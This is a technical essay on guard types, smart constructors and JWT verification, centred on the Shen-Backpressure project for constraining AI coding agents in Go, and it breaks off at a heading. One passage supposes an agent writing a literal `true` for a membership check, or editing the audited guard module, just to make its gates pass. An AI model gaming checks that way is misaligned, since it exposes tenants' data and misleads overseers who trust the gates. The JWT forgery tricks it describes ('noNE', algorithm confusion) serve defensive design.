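# Guard types and unverified constructors in code written by AI agents

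## Guard types, smart constructors and a worked example

A guard type is a data type whose values serve as evidence that a condition or relationship holds, for example that a user belongs to a certain organisation or that a payment has cleared. Functions that depend on the condition take a value of the guard type as an input, and code without such a value cannot call them. The compiler enforces this before the program runs, so a forgotten check causes a compile error instead of a data leak.

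The technique is older than AI coding tools, but it matters for them because a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs code in a loop, using tools) can add many functions in a day, and each one is another place to forget a check. Its usefulness depends on how guard values are created. If a function builds one for any caller that claims the condition holds, the value shows only that the caller made the claim, and an agent can do that as easily as a person can.

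### Types, constructors and modules

A type is a class of values together with the operations a program may perform on them. Examples include whole numbers, text and lists of either. A function's signature lists the types of its inputs and result, and the compiler checks every call against it. A constructor is a function, or built-in syntax, that builds a value of a given type. Programs are divided into modules, which are files or groups of files. A module's author exports some names for the rest of the program to use and keeps the others private. In Go, the language of the tenant example below, a module is called a package, and code outside a package can use only those of its names that start with a capital letter.

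Alexis King's *Parse, don’t validate* (2019) gives an example in Haskell, a language with a strict type system. A program reads a list of directories from its settings and puts its cache in the first one. The function `head` is meant to return the first element of any list, but an empty list has none. One fix is to have `head` return either an element or a marker for "nothing", and have each caller handle both. But callers then have to handle "nothing" even where they have already ruled it out. King's program rejects an empty setting at startup, yet the code that picks the cache directory still needs a branch for the empty case, which the programmer fills with an error message saying that this should never happen. If someone later removes the startup check, the program will still compile, even though that branch can now run.

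King prefers to change the input. Haskell's `NonEmpty` type consists of one element followed by an ordinary list, which may be empty. A `NonEmpty` value therefore always contains at least one element, so a version of `head` that takes a `NonEmpty` always has an element to return. A conversion function turns an ordinary list into a `NonEmpty` or reports failure, and the program calls it once, at startup. If someone removes that check, the startup code passes on an ordinary list where a `NonEmpty` is required, and the compiler rejects the program. King describes a `NonEmpty` value as an ordinary list "plus a proof that the list is non-empty".

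The title of the essay contrasts two ways of writing the same check. A validating function stops the program if the list is empty and otherwise returns no information. A parsing function performs the same test but returns a `NonEmpty`, which later code can then require. Programmers easily forget to call a validator, because no later code uses its result and the program compiles without it. King's example is a function that checks a list of keys for duplicates. If it instead returns a map, a structure that holds each key only once, and the rest of the program works on maps, nobody can skip the check. King also borrows a term from security research, "shotgun parsing", for programs that scatter their checks through the code that does the work. Such a program may act on one part of its input before checking another, and then has to undo what it did if the second part is bad.

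### Smart constructors

`NonEmpty` works because a simple data structure can enforce its rule. Many rules have no such structure, or only a clumsy one. HaskellWiki's *Smart constructors* gives the example of electronic resistors, which have four to eight bands. If the type stores the number of bands as an integer, the compiler accepts `Metal 23`. A smart constructor prevents this. It is a function that checks its inputs before building a value, and the module exports it in place of the type's own constructor. The wiki's version, `metalResistor`, builds the resistor if the number is between 4 and 8 and stops with an error otherwise. The check runs once, at construction, so later code does not need to repeat it.

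The check achieves little unless the module exports `metalResistor` and keeps `Metal` private. Otherwise, in the wiki's words, "a reckless user could bypass the smart constructor".

A programmer can also encode the number of bands in the type, so that the compiler rejects a resistor with three bands or ten. HaskellWiki does this by writing the numbers from four to eight as nested types, four layers deep for four and eight layers deep for eight. This works, but it is complicated for a range check. In 2019, King advised looking for a structure that excludes the bad values, and falling back on a private constructor behind a smart constructor where such a structure is impractical. Her example of an impractical case is an integer in a range.

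### Safety from structure and safety from trust

King returned to that fallback a year later in *Names are not type safety* (2020), after discussion of the first essay showed that many readers confused the fallback with the technique it stands in for. The 2020 essay compares two versions of a type for the integers from 1 to 5. One is an enumeration with exactly five values, `One` to `Five`. The other is a wrapper around an ordinary integer, with a private constructor and a smart constructor that rejects anything outside the range.

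The difference between the enumeration and the wrapper shows only when other code uses the values. A function that turns each number into a word ("first", "second" and so on) needs five cases for the enumeration, and the compiler can confirm that there are no more. With the wrapper, the function gets a plain integer, which by its type could also be 6 or -40, so the programmer has to add a branch for a case that should be impossible. If the range later grows to include 6, the compiler points to every function over the enumeration that lacks the new case, while functions over the wrapper still compile but fail at run time.

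King calls the enumeration's safety intrinsic because the type declaration itself rules out bad values, so we need to trust only the compiler's type checker. The wrapper's safety is extrinsic because it comes from the smart constructor and the privacy of the raw constructor, and it holds only as long as the module that defines the type is correct. That module is the trusted module, the small part of the program that may create such values freely. All other code, including anything an AI agent writes outside the trusted module, is client code.

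King compares wrapped values to tokens. The trusted module issues a token through its constructor functions. Client code can store the token or pass it along, but it cannot look inside the token or make one itself. To use the token, client code has to redeem it by calling a function from the module that issued it. In King's wrapped version of the non-empty list, `head` and `tail` redeem tokens, and they always find an element because the module never issues a token for an empty list.

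This guarantee depends on the people who maintain the module, because the compiler raises no error if one of them adds a function that lets an empty list through. For example, King shows that a Haskell programmer can have the compiler generate a routine that reads values from text, which any client can then use to turn the text `NonEmpty []` into a "non-empty" list with nothing in it. She therefore asks maintainers to document the rule wherever it is not obvious, audit every change to the module, and keep the module small. They then have much less code to inspect, and they can test it with large numbers of generated inputs. King thinks this approach works well in libraries, which change slowly and get a lot of scrutiny. She warns that constant change tends to weaken the module's boundaries in application code, where she would rather have the type's structure enforce the rule wherever practical.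 Her warning applies to a web service that a coding agent edits all day.

A wrapper type provides no safety if nothing restricts where code can wrap and unwrap it. King found an example in the codebase she worked on, a type `ArgumentName` around an ordinary name, which programmers wrapped and unwrapped wherever they liked. The type appeared to distinguish argument names from other names, but it prevented no mistakes. She argues that making programmers perform such conversions is not type safety, because they will do it without thinking.

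### From a property of a value to a fact about the world

So far, checking each rule has required only the value itself, as when deciding whether a list is empty or whether 23 lies between 4 and 8. *validation and business rules* (2023) uses a restaurant reservation to distinguish such rules from those that need outside information. The preconditions for a well-formed reservation concern only its constituent parts. Whether the restaurant can seat the party depends on the table layout, the other reservations and the opening hours, which are not part of the reservation. The essay treats this as a business rule rather than a condition for creating a reservation.

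Guard types exist to record facts that depend on such a wider context. For example, a value might record that user 17 is a member of organisation 42. A program can't determine this from the two numbers and has to rely on a row of a database table or a signed statement from a login service. No arrangement of fields can guarantee membership the way the separate first element of `NonEmpty` guarantees that a list isn't empty. The safety of a guard type for membership is therefore extrinsic, in King's sense. It is also harder to test than the safety of her list. A tester can pass a thousand random lists to a constructor and check whether each result is empty, but testing memberships also requires the membership records.

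Whether a guard value can be trusted therefore depends mostly on its constructor. A verified constructor itself establishes the relationship that the guard value stands for, for example by looking it up or checking a signature. An unverified constructor relies on the caller's word for that relationship, even if it checks the form of the inputs (such as that the user number is positive or the organisation's name is not blank). Both can produce values of exactly the same type, so a function that receives such a value has no way to determine which constructor built it.

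### Access to a tenant's data in Shen-Backpressure

Many web services store all their customers' data in one shared system. Each customer organisation is called a tenant, and the software must ensure that a request from one tenant's user never reaches another tenant's records. A service may have hundreds of functions that handle requests, and data can leak if even one of them doesn't check that the user is a member of the tenant.

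Reuben Brooks's project Shen-Backpressure, discussed on the forum Hacker News in May 2026, uses guard types to address the problem. The access rules are in a specification written in Shen, a functional programming language that lets programmers state their own typing rules as logical inferences, with premises and a conclusion. A generator turns the specification into guard types in Go.

For tenant access the specification sets out a chain. It begins with a login token, the piece of data that a browser sends along with each request once a user has signed in. (This token is an actual string of characters, unlike King's, which are a metaphor.) The login token leads to an authenticated user, the authenticated user to tenant access, and tenant access to resource access, which covers a particular item such as an invoice. Each step needs the value from the step before, so code that follows the chain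 cannot arrive at an invoice without having dealt with the login and the tenant on the way. In outline, with the supporting types and the error message simplified, the tenant step looks like this in Go:

```go
type TenantAccess struct {
    principal AuthenticatedUser
    tenant    TenantID
}

func NewTenantAccess(principal AuthenticatedUser, tenant TenantID,
    isMember bool) (TenantAccess, error) {
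    if !isMember {
        return TenantAccess{}, errors.New("not a member of this tenant")
    }
    return TenantAccess{principal, tenant}, nil
}
```

The upper part declares the guard type, which has two fields. Both field names start with a lowercase letter, so code in other packages cannot set them directly. `NewTenantAccess` starts with a capital, so other packages can call it. It takes the principal (the user or program on whose behalf a request runs), the tenant and a true-or-false value `isMember`, and returns either a `TenantAccess` or an error.

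Because `principal` is declared as an `AuthenticatedUser`, the compiler rejects a user number copied out of a web address. A caller can get an `AuthenticatedUser` only by going through the login step. The input `isMember`, however, is a plain boolean that the caller computes beforehand, and its type doesn't show that any check took place. One objection to the example is that a caller can simply write `true`.

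### The coding loop and its gates

In engineering, backpressure is resistance to a flow. The essay *backpressure is all you need* applies the term to coding agents. When no automatic check rejects an agent's bad output, a person has to read each result and type out corrections. People who add a second AI system as a reviewer often end up copying its comments back to the coding agent by hand, a role the essay calls "an expensive clipboard". It recommends using tests, types, benchmarks and review agents to send bad work back without a person in between.

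In Shen-Backpressure this happens at gates, automatic checks that must pass before the loop accepts an agent's work. After the agent edits the code, the loop runs the gates. If one fails, the agent gets the error output and tries again. The five default gates include a compiler run, a test suite, and an audit of the guard module. The audit is there because an agent that can edit files may edit that module too.

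Guard types take effect when the code is compiled. For example, an agent may have to add a page that exports a tenant's invoices as a spreadsheet, using an existing function that takes a `TenantAccess` to read the invoices. The agent first writes a call that passes only the tenant's number, as it might in thousands of other codebases. The compiler rejects the call and reports the expected type. To fix the error, the agent has to obtain a `TenantAccess`, and the signature of `NewTenantAccess` shows that this requires an authenticated user, a tenant, and an answer to the membership question. The agent therefore learns of the missing access check without a reminder or a reviewer's help. The compiler doesn't check whether the spreadsheet has the right columns, so the test suite has to.

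*shenmux* (2026), a later project from the same GitHub account, lets several clients attach to one command-line session. It also uses the specification at run time, with generated guards that call the Shen model each time a client attaches to a session, takes control of it or sends input.

Brooks claims that the pattern makes accidental bypass of the access rules practically impossible, but not deliberate bypass. A developer or an agent who forgets the membership check, or has never heard of it, now gets a compile error. The types alone will not stop somebody who sets out to get round them from inside the same program. The line between accidental and deliberate bypass is fairly clear among human colleagues, but less clear for an agent whose task is to make the gates pass. If the agent writes `true` for `isMember` because that clears the error, it has in a sense bypassed the rule on purpose,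 but without intending to get at the tenant's data.

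## What the constructor has to check

In the May 2026 discussion of Shen-Backpressure, the commenter singron, who had used guard types heavily in earlier work, objected to the example's constructors. Anyone who calls a guard type's constructor asserts that its inputs are related in the way the type records. `NewTenantAccess` checks only that a boolean equals `true`, so a caller can pass `true` and get a `TenantAccess` for any user and any tenant, whether or not the user is a member. If an AI agent writes the call, the agent makes the assertion. In singron's view this was backwards, because code that an agent writes should receive a `TenantAccess` and conclude from it that the user is a member, with no way to create one itself.

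The earlier steps of the chain have similar gaps. The rule for the login token requires only that the string is not empty. It doesn't require that the string has the format of a token, that a trusted key signed it or that it is still in date. The rule for an authenticated user accepts a user number without checking that the number came from the token. With names and inputs simplified, three lines are enough to get at a tenant's data:

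```go
token, _ := NewLoginToken("x")
user, _ := NewAuthenticatedUser(token, 17)
access, _ := NewTenantAccess(user, 42, true)
```

This code compiles, passes every check in the three constructors and grants access to tenant 42 as user 17, even though nobody has logged in and the code never reads the membership records.

### Why the compiler stops a string but not `true`

The compiler checks the types of values but not where they came from. It rejects the text `"17"` in place of an `AuthenticatedUser`, but it accepts both the literal `true` and the result of a membership query for a `bool` parameter.

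How much an input's type proves therefore depends on how hard it is to get a value of that type without doing the work. Any Go code can supply `true`, but an `AuthenticatedUser` has to come from its own constructor (leaving aside the language's escape hatches), so a constructor that requires one leaves authentication to that earlier constructor. The first constructor in the chain has no earlier one to rely on. It has to accept a string, because a request arrives over the network as text, and it has to check at run time whether that string is a genuine login token, because the string `"x"` has the same type.

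The boolean is still better than nothing. A programmer who runs the query, gets `false` and forgets to act on it gets an error instead of a tenant's invoices. But the constructor can't detect whether the caller passed a boolean without running the query.

### The soundness condition

Let R(u, t) stand for "user u is a member of tenant t". A construction site is sound if it creates a guard value for u and t only when R(u, t) holds. The soundness condition for the type is then:

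> A `TenantAccess` value implies R only if every construction site in the program is sound.

If every site is sound, each value was created only because R held, so R held for every value at the moment of its creation. (Whether R still holds an hour later is a separate problem.) But if one site is unsound, such as a support page whose author wrote `true` to get it working, then on some run that site creates a value for a user who is not a member. The function that exports invoices can't distinguish that value from one backed by a database query, so its input shows only that some code either checked R or claimed R, which is no stronger than "someone claimed R".

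One bad site weakens the guarantee even for unrelated code. A reviewer might trace the support page's values through the program and find that they never reach the export function, but the type was supposed to make such tracing unnecessary.

The condition also explains why verified constructors matter. If the constructor establishes R, every site that calls it is sound, however careless the surrounding code, and a reviewer only has to read one function. If the constructor is unverified, each site needs its own argument that it is sound. Suppose 200 request handlers each compute `isMember` separately, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all 200 are sound is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. Real mistakes are not independent, since programmers and agents copy code from one handler to the next, but a copied mistake makes every handler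 that contains it unsound.

In a chain of guard types, each step inherits the weaknesses of the steps before it. Suppose `NewTenantAccess` ran a correct membership query but the login step still accepted `"x"`. An attacker could claim to be user 17 and get into tenant 42, because user 17 does belong to that tenant. The query checks only user 17's membership, and only the login step can verify that user 17 sent the request.

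### Form, consistency and outside facts

What a constructor must do about an input depends on where the evidence for it lies.

Some properties concern the *form* of a single value, such as whether a string is non-empty, a user number is positive, or a login token has the right number of parts. The constructor can check these from the value alone. Form checks are useful because they catch damaged data early, but they provide no evidence about how the value relates to anything else, since a forger can produce well-formed data as easily as anyone else.

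Other properties concern *consistency* among the inputs. The user number given to `NewAuthenticatedUser` should match the one in the token, and a constructor that has both can compare them. Often it is better for the constructor to take only the token and read the user number from it, so that a mismatch is impossible. Matching inputs aren't necessarily genuine, though, because the caller could have made up both.

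The remaining properties are *outside facts*, which the constructor cannot check from its inputs alone. It needs a database to check membership, the login service's key to check that the service issued a token, and a clock to check that the token has not expired. Unlike a form check, a check of an outside fact can also fail because the information is unavailable, for example when the database is down. "Not a member" and "could not find out" are different errors for whoever runs the service, but the constructor must refuse to create the value in both cases.

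Once the constructor has a trusted source, checking an outside fact becomes a consistency check. With the right key, it can verify a signature by doing arithmetic on the token and the key, and with the right time, it can check expiry by comparing two numbers. But a constructor with the signature `NewLoginToken(text, key, now)` can implement the cryptography correctly and still accept a forged or expired token, because the caller can sign a token with its own key and pass that key in, or set `now` to a time before the token expired. The constructor has to get its keys, clock and database connection from somewhere the caller doesn't control.

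### Boolean blindness

The input `isMember` makes an outside fact look like something the constructor can check by inspecting the value. The value should come from a query run elsewhere, but a single bit doesn't record what question it answers or whether that query ran. Robert Harper, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized the term "boolean blindness" for this loss of information. Once a program reduces a result to `true` or `false`, the programmer has to remember where the value came from, without help from the compiler.

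Passing a literal `true` is the crudest example, but a programmer can also pass the wrong boolean by mistake. A handler may have one boolean for whether the user's account is active, another for whether the user belongs to the tenant, and a third for whether the user belongs to the tenant they looked at previously. `NewTenantAccess` accepts any of them, so passing the wrong one bypasses the access rule. This is a problem for Brooks's claim that the pattern makes accidental bypass practically impossible, at least for the version of the constructor that takes a boolean.

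Renaming the parameter or adding a comment does little, since neither affects what compiles. Wrapping the boolean in a type called `MembershipResult` helps only if callers can't create one freely, and then `MembershipResult` is itself a guard type whose constructor must do the lookup. It is simpler to follow King's advice to parse instead of validating, and have the database lookup return the guard value directly.

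### Moving the lookup into the constructor

In the revised constructor the boolean parameter disappears and the query moves inside. Brooks uses the name `CheckTenantAccess` for a function of this sort. One way to write it in Go is:

```go
func (m *Memberships) CheckTenantAccess(ctx context.Context,
    principal AuthenticatedUser, tenant TenantID) (TenantAccess, error) {
    var found bool
    err := m.db.QueryRowContext(ctx,
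        `SELECT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM memberships
         WHERE user_id = $1 AND tenant_id = $2)`,
        principal.id, tenant).Scan(&found)
    if err != nil {
        return TenantAccess{}, err
    }
    if !found {
        return TenantAccess{}, errors.New("not a member of this tenant")
    }
    return TenantAccess{principal, tenant}, nil
}
```

`Memberships` is a structure that holds the database connection, which the program sets up once at startup. The function queries the database for a row matching this user and tenant, and `ctx` lets Go cancel the query if it takes too long. If the query fails or finds no row, the function returns an error. Otherwise, it builds the guard value from the same `principal` and `tenant` it used in the query.

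The code still contains a boolean, `found`, but it exists only for a few lines inside one function, next to the query whose result it records, and no caller can supply it. A caller with a valid `AuthenticatedUser` can pass any tenant number, including one from a web address that an attacker typed, but a wrong number produces an error.

Programmers often pass a lookup function as a parameter so that tests can replace the database with a stand-in. If `CheckTenantAccess` took such a parameter on every call, client code could pass a function that always returns `true`, which is the unverified boolean in a less obvious form. Setting the database connection once at startup still allows tests to use a stand-in but doesn't let each caller choose the lookup, provided that request handlers can't build their own `Memberships`.

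The query itself now has to be correct too. Suppose its author leaves out `AND tenant_id = $2` and the matching argument. The function still compiles, and it works in a test database with a single tenant. In production, it gives any user who belongs to one tenant access to all of them. The tests therefore need to cover a user who belongs to one tenant and requests another, a user with no memberships, and a database that returns an error.

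### Checking the login token

`CheckTenantAccess` relies on `principal`, so the login step needs the same treatment. Brooks's example uses a JSON Web Token (JWT), a widely used token format. A signed JWT in its usual form has three parts separated by periods: a header that names the signing algorithm, claims (such as who the user is and when the token expires), and a signature. The header and claims are text in a reversible encoding, so anyone can write them.

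*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015), the format's base standard, gives a sample set of claims with the issuer "joe", an expiry time, and an `is_root` entry set to true. The same claims appear once in a signed token and once in an "unsecured" token, whose header gives the algorithm as "none" and whose signature is empty. The unsecured token is the equivalent of a literal `true` in Go. Both tokens are legal JWTs, and the standard requires conforming software to support "none". It also makes the issuer, audience and expiry claims optional and lets each application decide which ones it needs. A library that reports a token as valid may therefore have checked much less than the constructor has to establish.

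The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, has since added stricter documents. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) covers tokens that a program presents to a service to access data, and makes the issuer, audience, expiry and subject claims compulsory. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2020) gives general security advice for all uses of JWTs. A draft revision with the same title (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), dated 21 August 2026 and still formally a work in progress, adds attacks that have become known since the published version.

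A service that follows Bertocci has to make these checks before it accepts an access token:

| Check | What the constructor compares | What could get in without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The type field in the header with the marker for access tokens | Another kind of token from the same login service |
| Signature | The header and claims with the signature, using the issuer's key | Claims that anybody wrote |
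| Issuer | The issuer claim with the exact name of the expected login service | A token from a different issuer |
| Audience | The audience claim with this service's own identifier | A token meant for another service |
| Expiry | The expiry claim with the current time | An old token, for example one copied from a log |

The audience check is easy to overlook because a token that fails it can look valid in every other respect. Suppose a user gives a genuine token to a calendar service, which then presents it to the invoicing service. The signature, issuer and expiry are all correct. Only the audience shows that the login service issued the token for the calendar service.

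In Go the constructor might look like this, with the cryptography in a helper function, `verifySignature`:

```go
func (v *TokenVerifier) Authenticate(ctx context.Context,
    raw string) (AuthenticatedUser, error) {
    token, err := v.verifySignature(raw)
    if err != nil {
        return AuthenticatedUser{}, err
    }
    switch {
    case !isAccessTokenType(token.Type):
        return AuthenticatedUser{}, errors.New("not an access token")
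    case token.Issuer != v.issuer:
        return AuthenticatedUser{}, errors.New("wrong issuer")
    case !slices.Contains(token.Audience, v.audience):
        return AuthenticatedUser{}, errors.New("wrong audience")
    case !time.Now().Before(token.Expires):
        return AuthenticatedUser{}, errors.New("expired")
    }
    id, err := v.findAccount(ctx, token.Issuer, token.Subject)
    if err != nil {
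        return AuthenticatedUser{}, err
    }
    return AuthenticatedUser{id}, nil
}
```

The caller supplies only the raw string. The expected issuer, the audience and the keys come from the verifier's own settings, and the time comes from the system clock. Jones and Bertocci both allow a few minutes' leeway for clocks that disagree, but the code leaves this out. The inputs no longer include a user number, so singron's complaint that the number might not match the token no longer applies.

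Each test requires a claim to have the right value, so a missing claim fails. A token without an expiry time gets Go's default date, in the year 1, and counts as expired. Programmers sometimes write the audience test to reject a token only if the audience is present and wrong, but that test also accepts a token with no audience.

`verifySignature` needs the most care, because the token's header names the algorithm for checking it. A verifier that follows the header lets the caller choose how the token is checked. The obvious attack is to set the algorithm to "none". Some programs blocked that exact spelling but ignored case when reading algorithm names, and Sheffer and colleagues describe how an attacker could get past them with "noNE". They recommend listing permitted algorithms instead of forbidden ones, since nobody can foresee every bad spelling.

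A subtler attack exploits the difference between two common algorithms. With RS256, the login service signs with a private key and everyone else checks the signature with a public key. With HS256, a single secret key both signs and checks. An attacker writes false claims, changes the header from RS256 to HS256 and signs the result using the *public* key as if it were the HS256 secret. A library that trusts the header then runs the HS256 check with the only key it has, which is the public one. The signature matches, so the library accepts the forged token. The draft's rule that each key must work with exactly one algorithm prevents this.

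The key must also belong to the issuer named in the token. If a service accepts tokens from two login services and tries every key it has, either of them can sign a token in the other's name. A token's header may contain a web address for the key, and a verifier that uses any such address would check a forged token against the forger's own key. The draft treats header fields and claims as possible attacker input. Verifiers often look up the key's identifier in a database before checking any signature, and that identifier can contain text meant to alter the query.

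A valid signature protects only the data it covers, so the constructor must read the claims from exactly the data it verified. Some libraries accept signed tokens written as JSON objects, as well as the ordinary form, which separates its parts with periods. Sheffer and colleagues describe programs that verify a token in the JSON form but then extract the claims by splitting the same text at its periods. An attacker can arrange the text so that the library verifies one set of claims and the program reads another. A constructor with this mistake would correctly check one user and then return a guard value for someone else.

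The last step, `findAccount`, is there because the draft also requires the token's subject to correspond to a valid subject at the application. Bertocci describes how this could go wrong. Login services also issue tokens to programs that act for themselves rather than for a user, and may put the program's client identifier in the subject claim. If people can choose the identifier when they register a program, someone could choose that of a powerful user, and a service that looks only at the subject would mistake the program for that user. Bertocci makes the login service responsible for preventing this, so the constructor in the web service depends on a rule that it can't enforce alone.

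None of these checks covers tenant membership. An access token may contain claims about the user's groups or roles, and a service could read membership from them instead of querying its own database. The constructor would then rely on data from when the login service issued the token, which may be out of date. Bertocci leaves it to the service to decide what the user may do, and says it should combine such claims with any other information it has. The checks also don't protect against theft. The token only shows that the login service issued it for user 17, so if somebody copies it from user 17's laptop, `Authenticate` will accept it from them until it expires.

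### Brooks's reply

Brooks agreed with singron on the substance. He wrote that the example was meant to illustrate the chain of steps, and that a specification for real use would need at least a signature check, a link between the token's claims and the user, and an expiry time taken from the token. But he thought the objection applied to every smart constructor, including singron's own practice of putting "unverified" in the raw constructor's name and reviewing its callers. Any such design has to trust some code. In singron's practice that code is the small set of reviewed callers, and in Shen-Backpressure it is wrappers such as `CheckTenantAccess`, which query the database or parse the token and then call the raw constructor. To harden the design, Brooks would keep the raw constructors private to their package and export only the wrappers. Request handlers written by a language model could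 then call `CheckTenantAccess`, but could not call `NewTenantAccess` with `true`.

Brooks is right that every design requires some trust, since some code has to check membership in the database and all the other code has to rely on it. But his comparison holds only once the raw constructor is private. In his published example, any file in the program can call `NewTenantAccess`, so every handler an agent adds also has to be correct. If only the wrappers are exported, that requirement is limited to a few functions that rarely change. Brooks's remedy meets singron's objection, and they still differ only on whether to hide the raw constructor or give it an alarming name.

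The remedy also affects what a reviewer has to read. Brooks generates the constructors because he thinks a specification in Shen is easier to read than constructor code and gives a model clearer instructions than English does. A program can also check the specification for internal consistency, but a rule that grants access whenever a boolean is true is consistent. Another commenter pointed out that the compiler enforces what the programmer encoded, which may differ from what the programmer meant. In the hardened design, the specification covers the order of the steps and the test on the boolean, but the SQL query is in a wrapper outside it, so someone who reads only the specification will miss a query that lacks its tenant condition. Brooks lists a wrong answer from the query among the failures his tool does not prevent.

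He also said it might be possible to run the specification's own conditions at runtime, since Shen works inside many other languages, though he wasn't yet sure how practical that was. This would remove one translation step, from the rule to Go code, but the condition would still need to get the membership record from somewhere.

### Would a stronger type system help?

Another commenter, solomonb, asked why Brooks didn't put the rules in the program itself by using a language with richer types, such as Liquid Haskell or Lean. Liquid Haskell adds logical conditions to Haskell's types. A programmer can declare that a function's input is an integer between 1 and 5, and an automatic solver checks every call. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its types can depend on particular values, and a program can pass proofs around as it does numbers.

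In Lean, tenant access could look like this:

```lean
structure TenantAccess (records : List (UserId × TenantId)) where
  user   : UserId
  tenant : TenantId
  member : (user, tenant) ∈ records
```

The third field, `member`, is a proof that the pair of user and tenant occurs in the list `records`. The literal `true` can't fill this field because it proves nothing about the list. Lean also has a form of `if` that avoids boolean blindness. When a program uses it to test whether the pair is in the list, the "yes" branch receives a proof that it is, which the programmer can put in the `member` field. If the programmer used the proof from a test of something else, the code would not compile.

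This helps with facts inside the program. Lean can check that the user in a `TenantAccess` is the same user as in the login value, or that every path through `Authenticate` that returns a user has passed all the tests. These are the rules about form and consistency, which a Go programmer has to get right through care and testing.

But the proof is about `records`, which is just a list. Client code could write a list containing only the pair of user 17 and tenant 42, easily prove that the pair is in it, and obtain a `TenantAccess` for that list. To prevent this, the function that reads invoices must accept only the list that came from the database. No theorem in the program can identify that list, so the designer needs another type for "records loaded from the database", with a private constructor that only the loading code can call. This is a guard type whose safety is extrinsic, in King's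 sense, like the one in Go.

The loading code also relies on the query reading the right table, the database returning what it stores, and the administrators having entered the right members. A programmer can state these assumptions as a Lean axiom so that a reviewer can at least find them, but Lean will derive consequences from the axiom whether or not it is true. Similarly, for the login token, one could prove that a signature check follows its mathematical definition, but not that the key in the settings file is the login service's key.

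Brooks said that verifying a whole program is possible but takes far more engineering, and that his project is for teams who ship code in the languages they already use. He also praised Shen's type system for its flexibility, since it can express any computation. A commenter called zozbot234 considered this a defect, because type checking in such a system may never finish. Brooks accepted that risk because he thought a specification of an application's access rules was unlikely to be complicated enough to cause the problem.

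The commenter ianhorn works with AI agents in Lean. He writes function signatures that require a proof that the result does what he wanted, so an agent's code won't compile if it does something else. He found this a relief after other ways of coding with language models. He would like to protect his Rust code in the same way, but it uses third-party libraries that would be painful to give up, and he had not worked out how to combine Lean with Rust.

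## Tying a guard value to the right objects and the right moment

A guard value from a correct constructor can still give access to the wrong data. Code may use the value with an unrelated object, or after the fact it records is no longer true.

Brooks's published example allows a wrong combination in the last step of its chain, where tenant access leads to resource access. With names simplified, the constructor is:

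```go
func NewResourceAccess(access TenantAccess, resource ResourceID,
    isOwned bool) (ResourceAccess, error) {
    if !isOwned {
        return ResourceAccess{}, errors.New("resource not in tenant")
    }
    return ResourceAccess{access, resource}, nil
}
```

Suppose Alice is user 17 and belongs to Acme, which is tenant 42. Globex, another customer, is tenant 43 and owns invoice 9001. A request handler contains these lines:

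```go
access, _ := memberships.CheckTenantAccess(ctx, alice, 42) // Acme
invoice, _ := NewResourceAccess(access, 9001, true)        // Globex's invoice
```

The first line queries the database and finds Alice's membership. The second puts the resulting `TenantAccess` into a `ResourceAccess` for an invoice that belongs to Globex. The user, the membership and the invoice are all real, but the membership is for a different tenant than the invoice's. Better checks of the login token or the membership would not help, because both are valid. The constructor can't detect the mismatch because a `ResourceID` is just a number and doesn't include the invoice's tenant.

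The same thing can happen without a literal `true`. A user can edit either number in a web address such as `/tenants/42/invoices/9001`. If the handler checks membership for tenant 42, then checks only that invoice 9001 exists and passes that result as `isOwned`, Alice gets the invoice even if it belongs to another tenant. In the documentation for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, *Best practice* separates whether a user may use a feature from whether the user may access a specific resource. Alice's `TenantAccess` shows that she may use Acme's invoice pages, but the handler treats it as permission to access a particular invoice.

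### Comparing the identifiers

The repair is to have the constructor find out who owns the invoice and compare the owner with the tenant in the guard value:

```go
func (s *Invoices) CheckInvoiceAccess(ctx context.Context,
    access TenantAccess, id ResourceID) (ResourceAccess, error) {
    owner, err := s.findTenant(ctx, id)
    if err != nil {
        return ResourceAccess{}, err
    }
    if owner != access.tenant {
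        return ResourceAccess{}, errors.New("no such invoice")
    }
    return ResourceAccess{access, id}, nil
}
```

For invoice 9001, `findTenant` reads 43 from the database, but `access.tenant` is 42, so the function returns an error. The function has to read the owner from the database because, if the owner were a parameter, the handler could pass 42 and the comparison would succeed. The error message is deliberately vague so that Alice can't learn which invoice numbers other customers use.

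A function that consumes a guard value should read the object's identifier from that value instead of taking it as a separate argument. If `ExportInvoice` takes a `ResourceAccess` and a separate invoice number, a handler can get access to one invoice and export another.

This is enough while each function deals with one object. Some functions need two objects that belong together, for example to move a payment between two invoices of the same tenant. Such a function can compare the tenants when it runs, but its author has to remember to add that check, and a mix-up in the calling code shows only when somebody triggers it. The compiler can't catch the mix-up, because access to Acme and access to Globex have the same type, `TenantAccess`. It could if each tenant had its own type, but the list of tenants is known only at run time.

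### Brands

Kiselyov and Shan (2006), in *Lightweight static capabilities*, solved this problem for arrays, whose lengths a program also learns only while running. Position 7 is valid in an array of ten elements and invalid in an array of five, yet in both cases it is a plain integer. They add a type parameter, a blank that the compiler fills in, to the types of both the array and the position. They call this parameter a brand. In their OCaml version it works as follows:

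1. The program passes an ordinary array to a function called `brand`, along with a callback, which is a function containing all the code that will use the array.
2. `brand` calls the callback with the array, its lowest position (0) and its highest position (the length minus one). The types of all three contain the same brand, `'s`.
3. The callback has to compile for every possible `'s`. Its code can't assume that `'s` is the brand of some other array, so the compiler treats each brand as a new type.
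4. The two end positions are not yet safe to use, because for an empty array they are 0 and -1. A function called `index_cmp` compares a lower position, which is at least 0, with an upper one, which is less than the length n. If lower ≤ upper, then 0 ≤ lower ≤ upper < n, so both are inside the array, and the program gets them back with the type `'s bindex`.
5. The function `bget` reads an element. It requires an array and a `bindex` with the same brand, and it can skip the usual check that the position is in range.

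The program never stores the brand, so it adds no memory use or running time. In the slides for their talk, Kiselyov and Shan show an example that fails to compile, captioned "Can't open branded lock with unbranded key". They borrow the term "rights amplification" from work on capabilities, which are unforgeable references that carry permission to use something. For example, a can and a can-opener together give access to food that neither gives alone. Likewise, a branded position is useless without its array, and access to Acme should be useless without something that belongs to Acme.

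The compiler treats two brands as different even when the arrays have the same length. To use the first array's positions with a second array, a program calls `brand_as`, which compares the lengths at run time and gives the second array the first one's brand if they match. A similar function for tenants would compare two tenant numbers once. If they matched, the compiler would accept the two sets of objects together, and later code would not need to repeat the comparison.

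The guarantee rests on the small trusted module that contains `brand`, `bget` and the others.

### Names and proofs

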